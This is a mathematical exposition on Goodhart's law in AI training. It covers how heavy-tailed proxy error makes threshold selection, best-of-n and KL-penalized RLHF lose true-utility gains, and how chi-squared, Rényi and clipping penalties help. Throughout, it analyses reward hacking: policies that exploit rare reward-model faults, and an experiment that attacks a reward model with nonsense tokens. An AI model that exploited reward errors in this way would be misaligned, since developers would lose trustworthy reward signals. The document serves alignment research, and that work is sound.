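True value can also rise and then fall when the error is independent of it. Suppose a university admits every applicant who scores above t on an exam. The score U is the applicant's ability V plus luck X, which is independent of ability. As t increases, the average ability of admitted students may rise without limit, level off, or fall back to the average of all applicants. The result depends on how rare extreme luck is compared with extreme ability.

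This is the threshold model of optimization, in which a higher t means more optimization pressure. The average true utility of the outcomes the agent keeps is E[V | U > t].

### Normal error

Suppose V and X are both normally distributed with mean 0. Let k be V's share of the variance of U:

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The covariance of V with U is Var(V), and the covariance of kU with U is also Var(V), so the remainder V − kU has zero covariance with U. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence. The remainder therefore averages 0 at every score, which gives

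E[V | U = t] = k · t.

If V has a standard deviation of 1 and X has a standard deviation of 0.5, then k = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so outcomes with a score of 5 have an average true utility of 4.

| Share of outcomes kept | Average V, selecting on V itself | Average V, selecting on U |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.57 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.38 |
| Top one in a million | 4.95 | 4.43 |

Selecting on the proxy achieves 89% of the possible gain at every level of selection. The loss grows with selection, but more slowly than the gain. In the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa warn against treating this normally distributed case as typical, because most real quantities have much heavier tails.

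### A rare, large error

Now let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the error be 100 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. In the exam example, a software fault adds 100 points to one score in a thousand.

| Threshold t | Share of outcomes kept | Share of those with the fault | Average V | Average V if there were no faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.6% | 1.52 | 1.53 |
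| 2 | 2.4% | 4% | 2.27 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.89 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 97% | 0.13 | 4.23 |

An outcome with the fault passes all four thresholds almost regardless of its true utility, so these outcomes have an average V of about 0. At t = 4, about 3 outcomes in 100,000 pass without the fault, while 100 in 100,000 have it.

Over the range in the table, this error behaves like a heavy-tailed one, because the probability of an error above t stays at 0.001 while the probability that V exceeds t falls quickly. But this error is bounded, unlike a heavy-tailed one, so the resemblance ends near t = 100, where even an outcome with the fault needs a good V to pass. At t = 103 the average V is back to 3.28.

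### Why the tail matters

An outcome with true utility v passes the threshold if its error X exceeds t − v. Selection therefore favors better outcomes only to the extent that Pr(X > t − v) increases with v. The table shows the probability that an outcome with V = 1 passes, divided by the probability that one with V = 0 does.

| Error | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 110 | 15,000 | about 10⁴³ |
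| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, Pr(X > x) = 1/x³ | 1.95 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

As selection gets harder, the advantage of the better outcome grows without limit if the error is normal, but disappears if the error follows a power law, because a power-law error is almost as likely to exceed 100 as to exceed 99.

When a sum of heavy-tailed variables is large, the cause is usually one extreme term. Suppose two independent errors follow the power law in the table. Their sum can exceed 100 because one of them exceeds 100, which has a probability of about 2 in a million, or because both exceed 50, which has a probability of about 6 in 100 billion, some 30,000 times smaller. By contrast, if the errors are standard normal and their sum exceeds 10, two errors above 5 are about five billion times as likely as a single error above 10.

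The same holds when one term is V and the other is X. A high score usually combines a good outcome with a positive error if both terms are normal, but comes almost entirely from one term if both are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, the term with the heavier tail is the more likely source.

### Heavy-tailed error: the gain vanishes

Kwa and colleagues proved that catastrophic Goodhart occurs in the threshold model under four conditions:

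- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that for two independent copies X₁ and X₂ of the error, Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, tᵖ · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows.

Then, as t grows, E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V], the average under the base policy (their Theorem 5). The gain in true utility therefore goes to zero even though the proxy score rises without limit.

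The third condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. The limit is 2 because either of the two errors can be the extreme one. Power laws and log-normal distributions satisfy the condition, and so do distributions whose tails fall like exp(−xᵃ) with a between 0 and 1. If V is normal or bounded, the fourth condition holds for all of these error distributions.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four regions, using a cutoff h that grows slowly with t. For the 1/x³ error, h = √t works. At t = 10,000 the cutoff is 100, and an error above 9,900 is only 3% more likely than one above 10,000.

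1. **V below −h.** Such low values are rare under the base policy. Selection makes them rarer still, because the error must then exceed t by more than h.
2. **V between −h and h.** This region contains nearly all of V's distribution once t is large. Every outcome in it has almost the same probability of passing, so selection leaves the distribution of V almost unchanged.
3. **V between h and t − h.** Both V and X must be fairly large here, which is much less likely than one extreme error. These outcomes are so rare that they add almost nothing to the average, even though V can be nearly as large as t.
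4. **V above t − h.** Here V reaches the threshold almost by itself. These outcomes have a true utility of about t or more, so even a small share of them could raise the average. Their probability must therefore shrink faster than 1/t relative to that of an extreme error, which is why p has to exceed 1.

Only the second region affects the average in the limit, and there V is distributed as it was before selection.

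### Light-tailed error: the gain has no limit

Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues covers the opposite case. It requires that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that

Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | U > t] goes to infinity. The condition on X implies that its tail is lighter than any exponential and decays without large jumps. Normally distributed error satisfies this condition. V can have any kind of tail.

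To prove this, let c be any level of V. An outcome with V below c passes only if its error exceeds t − c, while an outcome with V above c + 1 passes whenever its error exceeds t − c − 1. As t grows, the probability of an error above t − c becomes negligible compared with the probability of one above t − c − 1, so almost every outcome that passes has V of at least c. The few exceptions can't pull the average down much, because selection doesn't lower the average V among outcomes below c. Since c can be as high as one likes, the average V of the outcomes that pass grows without limit.

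Kwa and colleagues tested both theorems by simulating best-of-n selection, with n up to 65,536 and 100 trials per setting. V had a standard deviation of 2 and the error usually had a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in the proxy came from true utility. With normal error, V kept rising. With log-normal error or power-law error from Student's t-distribution, V rose and then fell in all six combinations. The fall began at n of about 100 to 1,000 in five of them and near the largest n tested in the sixth. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, V never rose noticeably above its starting average.

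### Exponential error: the gain levels off

Exponential error is the borderline between these results. If Pr(X > x) = exp(−λx), an outcome with one more unit of V is exp(λ) times as likely to pass, whatever the threshold t. Raising t therefore improves the average V only up to a limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked this out for V spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the threshold reaches 1, raising it further doesn't change the average V. With an average error of 0.1, the average V stays at 0.90 for any selection stricter than the top 10% of scores. With an average error of 1, it stays at 0.58, barely above the 0.5 expected from a random pick. For normal V with standard deviation 1, the average approaches λ, so an average error of 0.25 allows a gain of 4 and an average error of 1 allows a gain of 1.

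*Whether or Where?* (2026) tested this borderline in best-of-n simulations with n up to 512, uniformly distributed true utility V, and six levels of correlation between V and the proxy. With normal error, V kept rising as n grew. With Laplace error, which has exponential tails on both sides, V showed no real decline at any of the six levels. With Student's t error of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, V eventually fell at every level, though later and by less when the correlation was higher.

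Student's t error has a power-law tail for any number of degrees of freedom, and the tail gets lighter as that number rises. With 30 degrees of freedom, V was still rising at n = 512. By the heavy-tail theorem, the gain must eventually vanish, but the theorem doesn't specify how much selection this takes, so an agent with a limited search may never reach that point.

### When both tails are heavy

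If true utility is heavy-tailed too, the result depends on which tail is heavier. Suppose the error again follows Pr(X > x) = 1/x³, and V follows a power law with a different exponent. For large t, the average V behaves as follows:

| Tail of V | Average V under the base policy | Average V among outcomes kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1/x²·⁵ | 1.67 | grows like 1.67t |
| 1/x³ | 1.50 | grows like 0.75t |
| 1/x³·⁵ | 1.40 | grows like 1.4√t |
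| 1/x⁴ | 1.33 | levels off at 2.67 |
| 1/x⁵ | 1.25 | returns to 1.25 |

In the first row, V has the heavier tail, so a high score usually comes from high true utility. The average error still grows, but only like 1.5√t. Thomas and Kwa point out that the heavy-tail theorem also applies with V and X swapped. If V's exponent were below 2, and so more than 1 below the error's exponent, the average error would return to its ordinary level. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls cases like this, where a heavier tail in true utility keeps optimization useful, "benign Goodhart".

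In the third row, the error has the heavier tail, but the average of V still grows without limit. Extreme values of V become rarer than extreme errors, but they are large enough to keep raising the average. The gain vanishes only in the last row, where the exponents differ by more than 1. This requirement on the exponents is the fourth condition of the heavy-tail theorem applied to power laws.

Using several evaluators can make the error's tail lighter if their errors are independent. A comment on the forum post suggests averaging enough evaluations to smooth out the heavy tails, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that an average has as heavy a tail as its worst component. With five errors that follow the 1/x³ law, averaging makes very large errors about 25 times rarer but leaves the exponent at 3. The median works better because it exceeds x only if at least three of the five errors do, which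 has a probability of about 10/x⁹. In the table above, replacing the single error with this median would allow unlimited gains in every row. The commenter doubts that evaluations can be truly independent in practice, since human raters tend to make the same mistakes.

### Correlation among the top scores

Thomas and Kwa study the average V among selected outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between U and V among the top scores. They call it weak Goodhart if this correlation goes to zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative, which makes further optimization harmful.

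The two measures agree for exponential error and uniform V, where the correlation is exactly zero once the average stops rising, but they disagree for normal error. In the earlier normal example, the correlation is 0.89 over all outcomes, 0.53 in the top 1% and 0.35 in the top one in a million, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that it goes to zero. Yet each extra point of U adds 0.8 to the average V. The correlation falls because the top scores are so close together that the differences between them explain little of the remaining variation in V. A low correlation among top candidates doesn't show that raising the threshold has stopped helping.

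A negative correlation between V and the score among the outcomes that pass is more serious, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang found one for uniform V with power-law error. Suppose the error follows the 1/x³ law and the threshold is 10. An outcome with V = 0 passes only if its error is at least 10. Errors above 10 average 15, so its average score when it passes is 15. An outcome with V = 1 passes if its error is at least 9. Errors above 9 average 13.5, so its average score when it passes is 14.5. The worse outcomes that pass therefore tend to score higher, and raising the threshold removes more of the better ones.

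As a rough guide for this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise keeping a share of outcomes at least as large as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to V's. A proxy with a correlation of 0.99 has a ratio of 0.14, so an agent should keep at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This guide is far too cautious for some other distributions. In one of their examples, V also has a power-law tail and the ratio is 1/256, but the harmful stage begins only when the agent keeps about the top one in four million outcomes.

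If V and the error both follow power laws, their theorem gives a negative correlation whenever the error has the heavier tail. Their derivation supports this only if the exponents differ by more than 1. If the difference is smaller, the derivation gives a positive covariance, which fits the third row of the table, where the average V keeps growing.

They also ran numerical calculations for log-normal error and uniform V, in which the average V rose, fell and then rose to a new high. They caution that the calculations may be unreliable. In any case, the heavy-tail theorem implies that the average must eventually return to 0.5, because log-normal error is subexponential and V is bounded.

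### Lost gains and active harm

Raising the threshold can lower the average V. In the example with the software fault, going from t = 2 to t = 4 reduces it from 2.27 to 0.13. But if V and X are independent, selection can't bring the average below that of the base policy. Thomas and Kwa leave the proof as an exercise. For any fixed error x, an outcome passes if V exceeds t − x. Removing the outcomes with lower V can't reduce the average, so E[V | U > t, X = x] is at least E[V]. This holds for every x, so it also holds when averaged over x, at every threshold and therefore in the limit. The same reasoning covers best-of-n, because a higher V never reduces an outcome's chance of having the top score.

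Independent error can therefore make the gain in true value smaller than the gain in the proxy, or make it vanish, but it can't turn the gain into a loss. A reader of the forum post objected that "catastrophic" is the wrong word for ending up where one started. The authors replied that they had chosen it to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model's complete loss of ability at one task after training on another.

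This lower limit on V no longer holds if the error depends on true utility. In the earlier example with one terrible outcome in 10,000, the proxy was wrong only about that outcome, and best-of-n ended well below the base policy's average.

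## Optimizing under a penalty for leaving the starting policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train chatbots to maximize E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where the proxy U is a reward model's score and π₀ is the base policy. The reward model learned from outputs like the base policy's, so its errors should be smallest near π₀. As with a threshold, the gain in true utility depends on the tail of the error. But under a KL penalty, a heavy-tailed error can raise the proxy score without limit while the policy stays close to π₀ in KL divergence.

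### Reweighting the base policy

The best policy under this objective reweights the base policy by exp(U/β). To derive this, let Z be the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy, and let π\*(o) = π₀(o) · exp(U(o)/β) / Z. Solving for U and substituting it into the objective gives, for any policy π,

E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Only the last term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions, so π\* is the unique best policy. The argument works only if Z is finite.

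The weight factors into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so if V and X are independent under the base policy, the best policy reweights each separately and treats V as if there were no error. For a fixed β, the error doesn't change the average true utility. It does increase the divergence from the base policy, because the distribution of X shifts too.

Suppose V and X are both normal with mean 0, and V has variance 1. Reweighting a normal variable by exp(x/β) raises its mean by its variance divided by β and leaves the variance unchanged. The average V becomes 1/β, the average error becomes Var(X)/β, and the divergence is (1 + Var(X))/(2β²). A budget of K nats therefore gives an average true utility of

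√( 2K / (1 + Var(X)) ).

With K = 8 nats and Var(X) = 3, the average V is 2. The average proxy score rises to 8, of which 6 is error, and shifting the average error uses 6 of the 8 nats. A proxy without error would have raised the average V to 4. True utility still keeps growing as the budget K increases.

### The most that a budget allows

No quantity with tails as light as a normal distribution's can grow faster than √K. Let Y be the proxy, the true utility or the error, measured from its average under the base policy. Suppose that for every λ,

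log E_π₀[exp(λY)] ≤ λ²σ²/2.

Statisticians call such a quantity sub-Gaussian. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two sides are equal. Using Y in place of U and 1/λ in place of β, the identity above shows that λ · E_π[Y] − KL(π ‖ π₀) is at most log E_π₀[exp(λY)]. A policy with a divergence of K therefore satisfies

E_π[Y] ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2

for every positive λ. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The same argument applied to −Y shows that the average can't fall by more than σ√(2K) either.

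Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that a better algorithm can't exceed this ceiling, because the ceiling depends only on the tails under the base policy. If the tails are closer to exponential, the ceiling rises to σ√(2K) + cK, where c depends on the tails.

If the true utility V lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence from the base policy in nats. Keeping K to 0.02 therefore limits the change to 0.1, however bad the proxy is. But if V averages 0.5 under the base policy, the bound is uninformative once K reaches 0.5, because the average can't change by more than 0.5 anyway.

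Mroueh also shows that if the proxy's overestimate of the gold reward grows by at least δ per nat of divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward rises by at most σ√(2K) − δK′, where K′ is the divergence of the policy that optimizes the gold reward with the same β. With σ = 1, δ = 0.25 and K′ = K, this bound peaks at 2 when K is 8 and returns to zero when K is 32. The bound reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but Mroueh assumes the growing overestimate and does not explain it.

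### Heavy-tailed error at almost no cost

The ceiling argument needs E[exp(λY)] to be finite for some positive λ. If Y is heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every positive λ, and Kwa and colleagues proved that no ceiling exists. If a quantity has a heavy upper tail and a finite average, then for any chosen level and any positive limit on the KL divergence, some distribution raises the average above that level while keeping the divergence below that limit (their Theorem 1).

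For the proof, we shift the quantity so that its average is 0. We choose a target c and a large threshold t, and let q be the probability that the quantity exceeds t. We then raise this probability to p = c/t, keeping the relative odds the same among outcomes above t and among outcomes below it.

- **The average.** Outcomes above t contribute more than (c/t) · t = c to the new average. The contribution of the other outcomes approaches zero as t grows, so the new average ends up at c or higher.
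- **The divergence.** It equals p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). For large t, p is greater than q, so the second term is negative. The first term is at most (c/t) · log(1/q). Because the tail is heavy, q is above exp(−at) for every a > 0 once t is large enough. The divergence is then below c · a, and a can be as small as one likes.

Each unit of increase therefore takes about log(1/q)/t nats. As t increases, this ratio goes to zero for a heavy tail, stays constant for an exponential one and grows for a normal one.

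The next table applies the construction to an error that follows Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Share of outcomes moved | Moved above | Rise in average error | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 90,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 9 million |
| 0.0001% | 10 million | 15 | 0.00003 | 900 million |

Rarer and more extreme errors produce the same increase in average error with less divergence. A normal error with the same variance would need at least 37.5 nats, by the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues plot a version in which the share moved above t is 1/t^0.8, slightly more than in the proof. The average error then grows without limit while the divergence goes to zero. At t = 10 billion, the increase is about 150 and the divergence about half a millionth of a nat.

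Theorem 1 concerns distributions of scores, but a language model generates text one token at a time. Theorem 3 shows that such a model can produce the required distribution. Each text corresponds to exactly one sequence of tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so setting each next-token probability to match the desired distribution over texts reproduces that distribution. The construction makes all texts with scores above t more likely by the same factor, so the divergence between the policies is no larger than the divergence between the score distributions.

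Theorem 2 shows that if the KL divergence is at most K, the average of a light-tailed quantity can rise only by a bounded amount, which goes to zero with K. This also follows from the ceiling argument. Let ψ(λ) = log E_π₀[exp(λY)], which is finite for small λ. The rise is at most (K + ψ(λ))/λ. Since ψ(λ) is roughly proportional to λ² near zero, setting λ = √K makes this bound go to zero as K does.

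Corollary 1 combines these results into what is called catastrophic Goodhart. If V is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy score goes to infinity while their divergence from the base policy goes to zero and their true utility ends up no higher than the base policy's. V and X don't need to be independent, because a policy this close to the base policy can hardly change the average V. For normal V with standard deviation 1, the policy in the last row of the table can change that average by at most 0.008.

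### Light-tailed error and a weak penalty

Theorem 4 is the favorable result. If V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper bound, and the proxy has a continuous distribution, then the average V under the best policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

The printed theorem is false because it doesn't require X and V to be independent, though Kwa and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that independence is needed. For example, let V be a standard normal variable and let X = −2V. Both are light-tailed, but the proxy X + V equals −V, so optimizing it lowers true utility without limit. The printed proof is also circular. It splits the outcomes at the median proxy score and then assumes the conclusion, that the average V goes to infinity.

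Reweighting gives a valid proof when V and X are independent. The best policy multiplies the probability of each value of V by a factor proportional to exp(V/β). For any level c, this raises the odds of V being above c + 1 rather than below c by a factor of at least exp(1/β). As β goes to zero, almost all the probability therefore moves above c, and the average V grows without limit for the same reasons as under threshold selection.

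This proof requires tails lighter than every exponential, so that Z is finite for every β. Suppose V is normal with standard deviation 1 and X is exponential with mean 0.25. If β is 0.25 or less, Z is infinite and no best policy exists. As β falls towards 0.25, the average V rises only to 4, the same limit as under threshold selection, while the average error and the divergence go to infinity.

### What training might find

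The theorems on heavy tails prove that bad policies exist but don't prove that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues describe these as one of many families of high-scoring policies. With a heavy-tailed proxy and a fixed β, no policy is best, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and the divergence both grow without limit, which could allow true utility to grow too. The reward models they tested also appeared to have light tails.

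They are more pessimistic about training that caps the divergence or keeps adjusting β to hold it near a target. To see why, suppose V is normal with standard deviation 1, and an independent fault adds 100 to the score of one output in a billion. Under the base policy, the fault raises the average score by only a ten-millionth.

| Objective | Outputs with the fault | Average V | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
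| β = 0.25, no fault | – | 4.0 | 8 |
| β = 0.25, with the fault | almost all | 4.0 | 28.7 |
| KL capped at 8 nats, with the fault | 42% | 0.2 | 8 |

With a fixed β, the best policy makes the fault almost universal but still raises V to 4. With the cap, improving V and spreading the fault draw on the same budget of eight nats, which can raise the score by 4 through better outputs or by about 42 through the fault. The best policy therefore uses nearly the whole budget on the fault. The error in this example is bounded, so a capped optimizer can lose almost all the available gain even when the error has no heavy tail in the strict sense.

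Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an informal model. In it, an AI can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how extreme those errors are. Once its score is very high, reducing quality would lower the score much less than exploiting errors less often would.

### Best-of-n with heavy-tailed error

Best-of-n can't produce the low-divergence policies in the Student's t table. It makes no outcome more than n times as likely, so it can't give 1% of outputs an error above 1,000 until n reaches about nine million. Raising the average error by 15 takes about 1,200 draws, a divergence of 6.1 nats. Beirami and colleagues cite findings that best-of-n gains about as much reward per nat as the best alternatives, but with this error it needs thousands of times as many nats as the policies in the table.

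*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the proxy score's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, the gain in proxy score under best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart in this case.

That conclusion holds for the proxy score but not for true utility. Best-of-n gives more weight to higher-scoring outcomes, so it is equivalent to selecting above a randomly chosen threshold, which tends to rise as n grows. If an independent error has a tail like exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1, and V has a much lighter tail, the heavy-tail theorem for thresholds applies, so the gain in V still goes to zero even though the proxy score slowly grows.

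### Penalties on large ratios

In the Student's t table, the chi-squared divergence rises a hundredfold from each row to the next while the KL divergence falls. A chi-squared penalty on those policies therefore grows as the errors become rarer. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound implies that any policy that raises the average of an error with variance 3 by 15 must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 15²/3 = 75, whatever the shape of the error's tail.

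Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes both penalties. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = log( Σ π₀(o) · [π(o)/π₀(o)]^α ) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. Higher orders put more weight on large coverage.

Zhang and colleagues derived the best policy under a limit on Rényi divergence. Unless the limit is loose enough for the policy to choose only top-scoring outcomes, the policy drops every outcome whose score U is below some threshold t and gives the others coverage proportional to (U − t)^(1/(α−1)). At α = 2, coverage above the threshold rises linearly with the score rather than exponentially.

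A Rényi divergence penalty blocks the construction from Theorem 1 only if its order α is high enough for the tail of the error. If the error follows the 1/x³ law, the construction still works for any α below 1.5, because the Rényi divergence of the bad policies also goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that the average of |U|^(α/(α−1)) is finite.

Their Theorem 5.2 limits the proxy gain when the tail of the centered score is at most 2 · exp(−(x/C)^θ). Under any policy, the gain is at most

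C · ( 2^(1/θ) · [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where c depends on α and θ. This rules out unlimited proxy scores at a fixed divergence, but it doesn't cover power laws such as Student's t. It also allows a gain of more than 2C when the policy hasn't moved at all. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound covers any error with finite variance and does go to zero with the divergence. As with best-of-n, the theorem limits the proxy score and does not guarantee any true utility.

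Zhang and colleagues also tested Rényi penalties on language models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model, the proxy, and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. To make the proxy's tails heavier, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs, so it wouldn't affect best-of-n. Under the KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and then levelled off.

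A second experiment used a model trained to attack a reward model by finding token sequences with abnormally high scores, a method that can produce nonsense text. Under the KL penalty, the attacked model's score kept rising, while the score from a second, separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the second model's score levelled off instead of falling.

All these runs used β = 1. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the same β is a stronger penalty at higher orders. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weaker optimization rather than from the form of the penalty.

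A chi-squared penalty also helps when rewards are bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and R, coverage can reach about exp(R/β) with a KL penalty, but is at most about 1 + R/β with a mixture of chi-squared and KL penalties (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*). For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 500 million and 21.

One of their examples has four possible responses. With 1,000 comparisons as training data, it looks like this:

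| Response | Probability under the base policy | True reward | Possible learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare, good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare, bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

There is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Nothing in the data then distinguishes the good one from the bad one, so the reward model may swap their rewards. If it does, the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.05 gives the bad response 96% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.02. With the mixed penalty and the same β, the policy gives the familiar response more than 99% of the time and averages 0.497. A larger β raises the KL-penalized policy's average, but only to about 0.47 at best. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to show that no choice of β gives the KL penalty a comparable guarantee.

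The method performs nearly as well as any policy that the base policy covers well. With n comparisons, the loss relative to such a policy is at most of order √(C/n), where C is its average coverage coefficient (lower means better coverage). The bound also includes a constant factor of e^(2R) from the standard model of how people choose between two responses. This factor is about 7 for R = 1 but about 22,000 for R = 5, so the guarantee may require a lot of data.

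Huang and colleagues' cautious alternative to best-of-n also uses a chi-squared penalty. It accepts or rejects samples at random, with probabilities that depend on the reward, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy did not fall as n increased.

### Bounding the reward

Designers can also remove the heavy tail by clipping each output's score at a maximum and minimum. The clipped proxy is sub-Gaussian, so the σ√(2K) ceiling applies and policies with almost no divergence from the starting policy can't have very high scores.

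The clipping level still matters. In the example with a fault in one output per billion and a cap of 8 nats, the average V is 0.2 without clipping. Clipping scores at 10 raises it to 1.5, and clipping them at 6 raises it to about 3.9, close to the 4 possible without the fault. V rarely exceeds 6 after optimization, so clipping at 6 removes most of the fault's benefit while leaving scores that reflect true utility mostly unchanged. Choosing that limit requires knowing roughly how high the true utility can go.

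Bounding the average score instead of each output's score doesn't work. If the objective is a bounded function of E[U] minus a KL penalty, and the error is heavy-tailed, the agent can bring that function close to its maximum with almost no divergence from the base policy. Every near-optimal policy then has true utility close to the base policy's, as Kwa and colleagues note.

Clipping can also introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true reward is heavy-tailed because financial returns are. If its rewards are clipped, all losses beyond the lower limit count the same, as do all gains beyond the upper limit. For instance, a trade that earns 1 with 99% probability and loses 200 otherwise has an average return of about −1. If the designer clips returns to between −10 and 10, the average becomes about +0.9, so the agent takes the trade.

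## When the error depends on the true value

The results showing unlimited gains with a light-tailed error, under a threshold or a weak KL penalty, assume that the error is independent of true utility. Thomas and Kwa doubted this assumption in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, where U is a human's rating of a plan. More complicated plans tend to have larger effects, so V varies more among them, and they are harder to judge, so X varies more too. Some very good plans may be easier to judge than ordinary ones, such as those with a formal proof that a computer can check.

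Kwa and colleagues show by counterexample that independence can't be replaced with the assumption that the proxy is unbiased, meaning its error averages zero at every level of V, even if the error also has a light tail at every level.

### Noise only among mediocre outcomes

In the counterexample, V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Otherwise the error is zero, so the proxy is exact for the best outcomes. The table compares this error with one that has a standard deviation of 2 for every value of V.

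| Threshold t | Average V, noise only where V is between −1 and 1 | Average V, same noise everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |

An outcome that the proxy scores without error passes a threshold of 5 only if its true value V exceeds 5, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. A mediocre outcome passes with an error of 4 to 6, and about 0.5% of all outcomes pass this way, so almost everything the agent keeps is mediocre.

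Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average V as 0, but it is 1. Among the noisy outcomes, those with V close to 1 need the smallest error to pass t, and with normal error this advantage grows without limit as t rises. Their conclusion still holds because the average V stays bounded. If the noise were the same everywhere, the average V would grow without limit.

A small change to the example makes selection harmful. If the noise affects only outcomes with V between −3 and −1, the average V approaches −1 as t grows. The base policy's average is 0, so optimizing leaves the agent worse off than not optimizing. This can't happen under threshold selection with independent error.

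A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that a smaller error for good outcomes is enough to eliminate the gain. With independent noise, good outcomes pass high thresholds partly because the proxy overestimates them as often as bad ones. Making the proxy more accurate only for the best outcomes removes the overestimates that help them pass.

### Normally distributed value and error

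Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied the case where V and X are jointly normal with mean 0. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X, and c their covariance. The proxy U = V + X then has variance a + b + 2c, and its covariance with V is a + c. Let

k = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

As with independent normal error, the remainder V − kU averages 0 at every score, so E[V | U = t] = kt. When the threshold t is high, most outcomes that exceed it score only slightly above t, so E[V | U > t] also grows like kt.

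The denominator is a variance, so k has the same sign as a + c. The covariance c can't be below −√(ab). If V varies more than X, then √(ab) is less than a, so a + c is positive and harder selection always raises the average V. If X varies more than V, c can be below −a, which makes k negative, and harder selection then lowers the average V.

For example, let a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. Each extra unit of V lowers the average error by 1.5, so better outcomes get lower scores on average. The slope k is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so harder selection lowers true utility without limit, even though V and the error both have light tails.

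The table shows the slope and the average V in the top 1% of scores, with a = 1 throughout.

| Variance of error b | Covariance c | Slope k | Average V in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 2.31 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.38 |
| 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.71 | 2.52 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.94 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.19 |
| 4 | +1.5 | 0.31 | 2.36 |

When c = −a, as in the fifth row, the proxy carries no information about V. Any score unrelated to V has this covariance, because its error U − V contains −V.

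Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a negative covariance raises the average V and a positive one lowers it. This is true of the slope when a is greater than b, but the opposite is true when b is greater than a. Even in the first three rows, the comparison depends on using the same threshold. A negative covariance makes the scores less spread out, so fewer outcomes exceed any high threshold. If the agent keeps the top 1% instead, the average V is highest with the positive covariance.

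They also state in their abstract that dependence doesn't change the result when both tails are light. The example with slope −0.25 is an exception, but their lemma excludes it by requiring V to have the larger variance. They proved that the correlation between U and V among outcomes above t approaches zero in proportion to (a + c)/t. In the example this correlation is about −0.53/t, so it becomes negligible as t grows, even though the average V falls without limit.

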